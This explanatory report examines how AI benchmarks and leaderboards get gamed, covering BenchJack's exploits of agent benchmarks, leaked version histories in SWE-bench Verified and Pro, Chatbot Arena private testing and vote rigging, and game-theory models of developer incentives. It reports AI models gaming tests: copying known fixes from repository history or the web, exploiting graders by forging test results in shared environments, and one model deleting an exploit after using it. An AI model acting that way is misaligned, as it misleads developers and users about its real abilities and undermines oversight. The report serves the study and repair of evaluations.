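Wang and colleagues next had a programming agent repair the flaws behind each exploit, and the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. But when the researchers ran BenchJack again on the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits for all ten. The percentages in the table come from the task counts Wang and colleagues report.

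| Benchmark | What agents do in it | Tasks passed by the first exploit | Tasks passed by a new exploit after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use websites | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Operate desktop software | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Five kinds of task | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix software | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Manage computer networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software | 100% | 80% |
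| SkillsBench | Apply programming skills | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning models | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Complete very long programming tasks | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four benchmarks in the table became much harder to exploit, with the success rate falling by more than half. Someone who checked only whether the old exploit still worked would have concluded that all ten were fixed.

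The researchers then repeatedly repaired and attacked those four benchmarks. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues describe this as a fall from near 100%, although AgentBench started at about a third. A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but a different attacker might still find some, because Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing in these tests.

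### Why some benchmarks cannot be patched

Most of the benchmarks that resisted repair let the agent and the grader work in the same environment. Suppose an agent has full control of a computer while it works on a task, and the grader then runs the tests on the same computer, relying on many of its programs and files. A repair can delete a suspicious file or check that a program is genuine, but the check also depends on software that the agent could have changed. The repair has to protect everything the grader uses, because an attacker needs only one unprotected program or file.

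Terminal-Bench could still be exploited after it was repaired. The new version surrounded the test results with a secret code to stop an agent from inserting false results from outside. But the agent still controlled the machine that ran the tests, so it could change how the results were produced. The grader then received false results with the correct code.

A lasting repair copies the agent's finished work to a separate machine that the agent has never controlled and tests it there. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a repair would hold was whether the grader's evidence came from outside the agent's control. Their repairs to SWE-bench Pro moved only part of the scoring out of the agent's environment and closed off its network access. The new exploit still worked on some Python projects but failed on all other projects.

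MLE-bench takes its tasks from public data-science competitions whose original data remain online. The repair removed the private answers from the agent's environment, but the new exploit recovered them from the public data. Closing this leak would mean changing the test material.

### SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified was created to correct flaws in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of problems from 12 open-source projects. Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct repairs, some failed because of how the evaluator had set up the computer, and some problem descriptions were too vague. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of reviewers at 93 and gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the 500 problems still contained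 errors.

The review concentrated on the problems and their tests, but the test environments had a separate flaw. They contained each project's version history, a record of every change to its code. Although the maintainers believed they had removed all changes made after the bug in question, some remained, so an agent could look up the real fix. The maintainers corrected the environments when they learned of this, but anyone who had kept an old copy still had the flaw.

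This apparently happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model from the Chinese developer IQuestLab. In early 2026 IQuestLab reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It also published records of the model's runs, in which outsiders saw the model consulting the version history. Wang and colleagues write that the model obtained about a quarter of its correct answers this way. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated environments, and it published a corrected score of 76.2% after rerunning the test.

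The difference was large enough to change the model's rank. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang et al., March 2026) lists scores for competing models, the highest being 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The original score would have put IQuest-Coder-V1 first, but the corrected score ties it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, behind four other models. The report gives the corrected score without mentioning the earlier one beside it.

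Copying accounted for less of the score than the number of copied answers suggests. A score of 81.4% means the model passed 407 problems, about 100 of them by copying the answers. If it had failed all of those on the second run, its score would have dropped to about 61%, but it passed only 26 fewer problems. The model could therefore probably pass most of those 100 without looking up the answers, either because it could solve them or because it remembered the fixes from training.

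### OpenAI's audit and the replacement

OpenAI began its own audit because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In other cases, they checked for features that the description omitted.

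In this audit, OpenAI found that the tests failed correct solutions, the same kind of fault it had tried to remove in 2024. Wang and colleagues, however, cite the audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass.

The audited problems were unusually hard, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the audit implies about 82 faulty problems. Even if all the others are sound, that is 16% of the full 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10%. If a model could not fairly pass any of the 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have come from remembering what the tests required.

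OpenAI tested how much of SWE-bench Verified models had memorized by having GPT-5 question three of them, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. IQuestLab's technical report still included one the following month.

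OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found some leaked material there too, but less, and no model could recite a complete fix. But its check only covered what models remembered from training. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) describes a Datacurve analysis that found SWE-bench Pro's environments also contained the full version history, including the correct solution. Most models ignored it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used it in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed.

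A later audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, found much more copying. In 57% of the Claude Opus 4.8 Max runs it examined, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the version history. When Cursor removed the history, restricted web access and ran the tests again, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

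Removing the history can leave other clues in place. One task in a related benchmark used a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test computer had a later version of jq without the bug, so the model could detect that somebody had solved the problem.

Both auditors had commercial interests in the subject. Cursor's tool competes with those of other AI companies, and Datacurve sells programming data to AI developers and was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, Datacurve itself had to retract some DeepSWE scores because its testers had leaked answers to a model through the version history.

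OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. The original SWE-bench team has meanwhile turned to different kinds of test. CodeClash, from November 2025, gives models a goal instead of a defined task, and ProgramBench, from May 2026, asks them to write whole programs from scratch.

### Finding errors one question at a time

BenchJack was designed to find ways of raising a score. Other audits look for individual questions with bad tests or wrong answers, and these can be cheap too. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes an audit that one person, jonathanpgabor, carried out on Terminal-Bench 2, an updated version of the command-line benchmark. The benchmark's makers had been unusually careful. People had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the makers had also set an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. The auditor gave each task's instructions, files, official solution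 and tests to Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than any available to the makers, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task.

The model gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. When jonathanpgabor checked them, he confirmed problems in ten. Two were false alarms, and three were outside his expertise. In one of the ten, an agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version, but the tests check only the final files, and an agent could find copies of those elsewhere. In another, the official solution breaks the task's own instructions. He discloses that he was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for this kind of audit.

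In his audit, he read the tasks one by one and found faults in about a dozen. BenchJack's exploit for Terminal-Bench attacked the environment the tasks share, not the tasks themselves. A reviewer can spend three hours carefully checking each task and still miss a flaw that lies outside the tasks.

The Stanford researchers Koyejo and Truong look for faulty benchmark questions using a statistical method from the theory of educational and psychological measurement. Models that do well on most of a benchmark should also do well on a typical question in it, so if unusually many models fail a question, the question itself may be at fault. The method flags such questions, a language model generates reasons for suspecting some of them, and people make the final decision. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of the questions flagged in nine popular benchmarks had demonstrable faults.

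This makes reviewers much more efficient, but the figure does not measure how many faulty questions the method missed. Searching for questions that too many models fail is also more likely to find tests that reject good answers than loopholes that let bad answers through. It would probably have helped with the faults that OpenAI's audit found, but done little about the leaked version histories.

Correcting a benchmark takes work even after somebody has found the errors. jonathanpgabor proposed that benchmarks should release small corrected versions, as software projects do, and rerun models only on the tasks that had changed. A benchmark maintainer replied in the comments that this is harder than it sounds, because developers withdraw old models, so nobody can test them again, and running agents takes a lot of time. People also want a benchmark to stay the same so that they can compare results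 from different years.

### Four outcomes

These cases had four outcomes, and a flaw can have more than one. It may be exploited quietly, meaning that it raises scores before readers know about it, whether or not the developer intended this. It may be known but unused, it may be repaired, or users may abandon the benchmark. These categories are inferred from the cases. The last column gives the time between a flaw's discovery and the response, where the dates are known.

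| Flaw | Outcome | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Version history in SWE-bench Verified, used by IQuest-Coder-V1 | Exploited quietly, then repaired | Less than three months to a corrected score |
| Faulty tests and leaked problems in SWE-bench Verified | Abandoned by OpenAI | OpenAI announced the audit and its decision together, 18 months after publishing the benchmark |
| Version history in SWE-bench Pro | Exploited quietly; OpenAI later abandoned the benchmark | One to two months after press coverage of the leak |
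| Weak tests in Terminal-Bench 2 | Known, with no evidence of use | Unknown |
| Shared environments in Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench and FrontierSWE | Known; BenchJack's exploits not seen in normal use | One round of repairs failed |
| Scoring flaws in WebArena and OSWorld | Repaired by Wang and colleagues | Three rounds of repair |

Wang and colleagues describe their repairs as merged or proposed, so the public versions of WebArena and OSWorld may not include all of them. The short delays in the table are counted from when a flaw became public, so they leave out the time it existed before anyone reported it, which could be much longer. After the maintainers of SWE-bench fixed the version-history leak in their benchmark, it appeared again in SWE-bench Pro.

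Models clearly do exploit flaws that they can find and use during a test. The version histories are one example, and others predate BenchJack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit the scoring in more than 30% of runs, according to Wang and colleagues. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked. In GSO, a benchmark for making software faster, more than half of o3's apparent solutions exploited the scoring, as did all of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to jonathanpgabor. Some exploitation may also leave little trace. Anthropic documented a case of its model Mythos Preview deleting an exploit after using it.

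The premise is also false for some leaderboards, since companies used private testing on Chatbot Arena. It holds better for the complete exploits that BenchJack wrote. No developer in these cases published a score of 100% obtained that way. A plausible reason is that a perfect score on a difficult benchmark would make readers suspicious, and anyone who examined the run would see that the model had solved nothing. IQuest-Coder-V1's 81.4% was just above the best competing score and looked like ordinary progress until people read the records.

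## Why gaming a leaderboard makes its error larger

Each trader who buys an underpriced asset shrinks the pricing error and leaves less profit for the next trader. Competition on a leaderboard makes the error larger, because each developer who finds a way to game it publishes a score that is further from the truth. A second developer using the same method can cancel the first one's lead, but the first one's score stays inflated.

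Gaming here means exploiting a flaw on purpose. It includes fooling the scoring software and training a model for one test in ways that do little for its general ability. A developer whose rank depends on a flaw has good reason to keep quiet about it, because disclosing it would let rivals copy the method and the organisers repair the test.

### What a place is worth and what it costs

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat rankings based on public votes as a credible sign of quality. Measuring models has also become a business. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from its paid evaluation service by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

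The top models' scores are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 first for text in early September 2026 with 1507 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash eighth with 1494. On a chess-style rating scale, a 13-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes between the two models. A very small advantage can therefore move a model up several places.

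Such an advantage can take little extra training. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of models, on practice questions for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They treated the larger models as more capable. From the resulting curves, they estimated that 18 extra training steps, or 144 practice examples, would let one model overtake the next larger one. This kind of preparation uses no leaked questions. The researchers point out that it is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often do not forbid it.

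Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with data from Chatbot Arena. They trained three copies of a small model for the same length of time, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users with answers marked by a language model, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over to a different kind of test.

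Arena objects that this experiment used a fixed set of questions and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But a test that ranks ordinary models correctly may still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on similar questions, so the size of the gain on Arena itself remains uncertain.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

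Singh and colleagues combined records of two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 of the site's anonymous contests in early 2025. Besides the 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, they found 16 more from Meta on Arena's image leaderboard, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

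They could not see how the private versions had scored, so they entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies received 1069 and 1052 points, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which received 1097 and 1059 points, with nine models between them. In either case, a developer allowed to publish only the better score would have gained several places.

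The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Access to data was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Arena's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. The data remains useful because users repeat requests. Of the requests the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

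Arena disputed much of this. It said any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that large companies tested more because they built more models. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

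The more important disagreement is about how much private testing helps. Arena said the simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. It calculated that a developer who tests 50 versions and collects 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

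In September 2026, eleven points would still have lifted the eighth-placed model level with the second. Arena is right that such a gain would not last. Claude Fable 5 had 27,189 votes by then, and with that many votes, luck in the first 3,000 would add only about one point. Luck therefore matters most around a model's release, when the ranking also gets the most attention.

Private testing also shows developers which version Arena's users like best, and more votes do not remove that benefit. Arena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers identify their best model. That is reasonable if a buyer wants what Arena's voters want, but if the buyer needs something else, the score exaggerates how well the model will suit them, because the developer chose the version that voters preferred.

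Arena stressed in its first public reply that it published only the score of the model the developer released. The programmer Simon Willison answered that this missed the point, since a company could still enter dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other results unpublished.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), still let developers test several versions and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. In its reply, Arena had promised a more exact threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for developers who had tested more than ten versions at once.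 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records no limit on private versions between May and October.

Arena accepted some of the criticism. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired, and Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

### Two developers and one flaw

An example with invented numbers shows why developers might game a test even if none of them moves up in the ranking. Developer A's model can repair 62 of the 100 bugs in a benchmark, and developer B's can repair 60. For $1 million, either developer can exploit a flaw that adds 15 points to its model's score. Customers spend $10 million in total. They would split it equally if the scores were tied, and each point of difference moves $0.2 million to the developer with the higher score. The table shows each developer's sales minus the cost of gaming, in millions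 of dollars.

| | B does not game | B games |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not game** | A earns 5.4, B earns 4.6 | A earns 2.4, B earns 6.6 |
| **A games** | A earns 7.4, B earns 1.6 | A earns 4.4, B earns 3.6 |

Each developer earns $2 million more by gaming, whatever the other does, so both do it and publish scores of 77 and 75. A still leads by two points, and each developer has wasted $1 million. Customers can tell which model is better, but they expect each model to repair 15 more bugs than it can. An honest third developer whose model repairs 70 bugs would rank last, even though its model is the best of the three.

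If only A then withdraws its inflated score, it falls 13 points behind B and loses $3 million in sales. If A exposes the flaw and the organisers immediately correct both scores, its lead is two points again and its sales are what they were before. A has gained nothing by doing the work and admitting what it did, and B is in the same position.

This would change if the developers had to pay the $1 million again for every new model. Both would then save money if someone got the flaw fixed, though each would prefer the other to do it. But if high scores persuade customers to spend more on AI overall, both have another reason to say nothing.

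If only B games the test, A earns $2.4 million. Gaming it too would raise this to $4.4 million, while getting B's score corrected would raise it to $5.4 million, minus the cost of exposing the flaw. Exposing the flaw is better only if it costs less than $1 million and A can be sure it will work.

### Games in which only rank counts

In the example, customers respond to the size of the lead. Chen and colleagues assume instead that only rank matters. Their players are an organiser, who sets the rules of the test, and several developers, who know how good each other's models are. The organiser wants a ranking by true ability but cannot observe it. Each developer chooses how much effort to spend on the test, and its payoff is:

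payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

R(rank) is the reward for the model's final rank, e is the effort spent on gaming, and c(e) is the cost of that effort. Chen and colleagues ask whether this game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

They prove that in any equilibrium, nobody games the test. The developer in last place gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it makes none. The developer just above then needs no effort to stay ahead, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top. But this outcome is stable only if overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. If overtaking costs less than that for even one place, the game has no equilibrium.

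Suppose first place is worth $10 million to developers A and B, second place is worth nothing, and gaming still costs $1 million. If neither games, A is first, and B can spend $1 million to win $10 million. A responds by gaming too and regains first place. B is now wasting its money and would do better to stop. Once B stops, A can stop too, which gives B a reason to start again. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is an endless contest over small advantages, and that a stable but wrong ranking is a lesser concern.

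One proposal is for organisers to give every model the same extra training for the test before scoring it. Practice helps less and less as a model approaches its limit, so any gaming beyond this shared preparation achieves little. In the Winogrande experiment, 3,000 steps of shared training raised the effort needed to change the ranking from 18 steps to 384,668. The larger figure is a projection, because the training ran for only 3,000 steps. The method also takes extra computing, and companies with closed models would have to let an organiser train them.

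A developer can also climb a leaderboard by luck, without training for the test. Hays and colleagues model a ranking based on votes, in which developers decide how many copies of each of their models to enter. Developers benefit from having the top model, either overall or in a category such as open or cheap models. A developer with one of two equally good entries has a 50% chance of coming first. If it adds an identical copy, it owns two of the three equal entries, so its chance rises to about 67%. Hays and colleagues prove that copying benefits the developer when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning.

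To prevent this, they would ask developers to rank their own models. If the votes put a developer's second choice above its first, both receive the lower of the two scores. A developer that submits two identical copies therefore always gets, as its best score, the score of the copy it ranked first, so the other copy gives it no extra chance at a high score. What a developer can still gain by cheating roughly halves each time the number of votes quadruples. The analysis assumes that every entry is public, so it does not cover tests whose results only the developer sees.

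Organisers can also make gaming harder by changing how they combine results from different tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) considers a single developer who trains a model on the test data for some of a benchmark's tasks and so takes first place on them. The developer wants to reach the top of the overall ranking by training on as few tasks as possible. This problem is mathematically the same as bribing voters in an election, with each task as a voter and each model as a candidate.

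They applied this to BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, using the scores of 4,507 models. If the ranking uses average scores, the typical model has to train on 13 tasks to come first. If it uses the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task, the typical model has to train on 22. A likely reason is that one very high score can make up for several poor ones in an ordinary average, whereas the share of rivals beaten on a task can't exceed 100%. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the two figures were 16 and 44.5.

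Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under the second rule, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weak protection, because a developer can often find a good enough set without finding the smallest one. Their figures describe the typical model out of thousands. A model already near the top would presumably need fewer tasks, and its developer has the most to gain.

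### Crowded rankings and influence over the test

Honest competition can make gaming more tempting. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who invest in real abilities such as mathematics and programming. Each developer's payoff is the share of comparisons it wins against rivals, minus the cost of the investment. Developers with similar methods tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. As further improvements become harder, followers can catch up with the leaders.

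Arena's records fit this. Raman and colleagues found that developers improved most where they lagged behind, that they kept some of their particular strengths, and that the top of the ranking grew more crowded. They did not study gaming, but if Chen and colleagues are right that gaming is worthwhile when models are close together, crowding should make developers more tempted to do it.

Developers may also be able to influence what a test measures. On a benchmark that is half programming and half writing, a model that scores 80 in programming and 60 in writing gets 70 overall, as does a rival with the opposite scores. If programming is raised to 70% of the total, the first model gets 74 and the rival 66, although neither model's answers have changed. An outsider who checks each question will find nothing wrong.

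Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as an equation for the weight of each question:

weight = original weight + λ × influence × advantage

Here λ measures how open the benchmark's designers are to influence, and the last term represents whether the question suits the firm. The firm's payoff is its reward for the score, minus what it spends on improving the model, preparing for the test and gaining influence. Esposito and Zhang conclude that firms try harder to influence a benchmark when more depends on the score and when its designers are easier to influence. This conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions, and they do not measure how often firms influence benchmarks. They add that choosing which questions to include has the same effect as changing the weights and is more common in practice.

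OpenAI's ownership of 300 FrontierMath questions may give it such influence, though ownership alone does not show that the company used it to favour its own models. A benchmark can also emphasise the wrong things without any influence from developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market with 13 benchmarks modelled on those of 2023. Together, these benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and programming than consumers do, and at times too little to communication and safety. A developer that follows the scores then invests in the wrong mix of abilities, even if it never games a test.

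### What holds developers back

Damage to a developer's reputation is one deterrent. In April 2025 Meta ranked high on Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the ranking and promised to change its rules. Under the 2026 rules, a developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

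Concern for reputation deters developers most when outsiders can see what they did and recognise it as deceptive. Anyone could compare Meta's two models. Training on practice questions, or choosing the best of many private versions, leaves outsiders much less evidence, and a developer who is caught can reply that the rules allowed it.

Rivals are more likely than most people to look for gaming and to understand what they find, as Cohere's researchers did on Arena and Cursor did on SWE-bench Pro. But rivals lack some of the evidence. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but couldn't see their scores. A rival that games the same test also has little reason to speak up, as the example of A and B shows.

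Customers can protect themselves by testing models on their own work, because a developer cannot prepare for questions it has not seen. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies this as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model that is good at everything society needs, and a developer, who wants a high score. A developer that knows which tasks will count has no reason to improve on any others, but if the evaluator draws tasks at random from a secret list, the developer's best choice is to do well on everything it thinks might appear.

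The protection weakens as the evaluator reveals more tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that if a developer starts with an accurate idea of what society needs, the harm is at most proportional to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed in each round, this fraction is about 5% after one round and 50% after twenty. Using fewer tasks reveals less but makes the scores noisier.

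A customer who tells nobody the questions or the results avoids most of this leakage, but private tests are usually small. On 50 tasks, a model that succeeds 60% of the time will often score seven points too high or too low by chance. With such a test, the customer would probably notice that a published score was 15 points too high, but could not tell whether A's model was better than B's. Unless the customer publishes the result, other buyers still see only the published scores of 77 and 75.

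## Why the person who finds a flaw can seldom profit from exposing it

Suppose an outsider works out why the published scores of 77 and 75 are both 15 points too high. An investor who knew a share was overpriced could profit by selling it short, but the outsider cannot do the same because no one can own or sell a benchmark score.

Trading the developer's shares is a poor way to profit from finding a flaw. One coding score hardly affects the share price of a company as large as Google, and outsiders cannot easily bet against a private company. Competitors are better placed because they may win customers when a rival's score falls, but someone with no product to sell cannot gain this way.

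### Betting on a leaderboard

Prediction markets seem to offer a way to profit from exposing a flaw. Their contracts pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 60%. Two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, sell contracts on which model or company will lead an AI ranking. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists monthly trading in contracts on Arena's text leaderboard, which adds up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. These totals count every trade, so the amount anyone could have won was much smaller.

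The contracts pay out on the published ranking, whether or not it is right. The official name of Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024) refers to the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and Google models, but the contract settles on the difference between their Arena scores. For December 2026, both exchanges use the text leaderboard without "style control", Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters regardless of content. Traders are therefore forecasting a ranking that omits a correction Arena already knows how to make.

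Under the terms of Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a contract on which model ranks first in Arena, the exchange checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen day and ignores any later revision, even one that corrects an error. Kalshi has the same rule for a contract on LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly rewrite its questions. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, traders in August were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic to lead LiveBench's coding ranking at the end of the year, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Both groups were predicting the ranking, so neither had to consider whether LiveBench's coding score measures coding skill.

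Traders can profit from noticing a mistake. Raab (2025) describes how Foster McCoy, a day trader, saw that people were misreading a ranking site in favor of OpenAI's new GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Google, other bettors came to agree with him, and he sold within hours for a gain of $10,000. According to the article, published in Mint, he had made $170,000 on Kalshi since the start of that year. This was arbitrage in the full sense, since his trade helped move a wrong price. But the error was in how people read the ranking, and the ranking itself did not change.

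### When exposing a flaw would win the bet

A finder could still use these contracts to bet that a ranking will change. Suppose a contract on the leading model costs 90 cents and one on the runner-up costs 10 cents. The finder has $90 and knows that the leader ranks first only because of a flaw in the evaluation.

| What the finder does | If the organiser corrects the ranking before the check | If the organiser does not |
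|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and buys 100 contracts on the leader | Loses $90 | Gains $10 |
| Buys 900 contracts on the runner-up and publishes the flaw | Gains $810 | Loses $90 |

If the finder says nothing, a correction is unlikely and the $10 is nearly safe. Publishing is the better bet if it gives more than about a one-in-nine chance of a correction in time. A leaderboard contract can therefore reward exposure quite generously.

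The conditions are narrow, though. The flaw has to affect which model comes first. If it adds 15 points to both leading models, exposing it doesn't change the contract's outcome. The organiser also has to act before the check, and organisers can be slow. OpenAI took one to two months to drop SWE-bench Pro after the press covered the benchmark's leaked answers. A finder who bets on Kalshi also needs the model that finishes first to be listed there. DeFi Rate reports that in July, September and October 2026 none of the models Kalshi had listed finished first, so every contract paid nothing.

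The potential profit is limited too. Kalshi's October market had a volume of about $97,000, and a large order in a market that small would raise the price the buyer pays. Kalshi's terms also set an accountability level of $25,000 per contract for each member, the size at which an exchange may ask about a trader's position. Most benchmarks have no such market.

Someone who finds a flaw might not be allowed to trade on it anyway. The rules of one Arena contract, Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?*, exclude employees of the organisation that publishes the ranking and anyone who holds material non-public information about it. Unpublished proof that the ranking is wrong could well count as such information.

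Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* is more permissive. It allows an amateur meteorologist to trade on a private forecast built from public data, which suggests that someone who audited a public benchmark could trade too. But it bans trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome. It is unclear whether that ban covers a researcher whose report would lead Arena to change its ranking.

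Employees of AI companies often know the most about inflated scores, but they risk being fired or prosecuted if they bet on what they know. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays a report that OpenAI fired someone for using its confidential information on prediction markets. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud over Polymarket trades that made $1.2 million (Allyn, 2026, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*). Those bets were on search trends, but using inside information to bet on leaderboards would carry a similar legal risk.

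### Betting and then moving the ranking

The same contracts can pay people to make a ranking less accurate. Two papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference suggest this might not take many votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking in a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena without defences such as bot protection. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* used about 1.7 million real past votes, and its best strategies needed only hundreds of new ones. Neither result shows what an attack on the live site would cost today, because the site has since added defences.

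An anonymous internet user claimed to have made thousands of dollars by rigging Arena votes and betting on the result. Arena replied that it had protections against such votes, and the public evidence does not show who was right.

A better documented case comes from music. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, a company that sells bot protection, describes a song that briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Traders on Kalshi had put the chance of this at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it judged artificial and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the contract on the original chart. There is no public proof that a bettor paid for the streams, but the case shows that a false result only has to last until the exchange settles the contract.

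Castle points out that the exchange keeps the trading fees while the organisation behind the ranking pays to investigate the fraud. Some of these organisations have little money for that. Kalshi settles its coding contract using LiveBench, which depends heavily on its creators' willingness to keep it going, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

### Selling a flaw without giving it away

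The finder could instead try to sell the information directly, but would then face a problem that Kenneth Arrow described. If the finder emails a benchmark's maintainers to say, "Your test has a serious flaw, and I will tell you what it is for $20,000," the maintainers cannot tell whether the flaw is serious, trivial or invented. If the finder explains it to convince them, they can fix it without paying.

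Economists have looked for ways around this problem. Kondo and Papanikolaou describe work by Anton and Yao on sellers who reveal part of an idea to signal the value of the whole. This approach suits some evaluation flaws unusually well. Someone who can make an empty program score 100% can show the maintainers the score and keep the method secret, which proves that the flaw exists and is serious. A trader could not so easily prove the worth of an idea about bond prices.

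But maintainers learn from the demonstration that a flaw exists, and may then find it with an automated auditor such as BenchJack. Partial disclosure also works badly for small errors. Most large benchmarks have a wrong answer somewhere in the key, so saying that one exists is worth almost nothing, while giving the question number reveals the whole finding.

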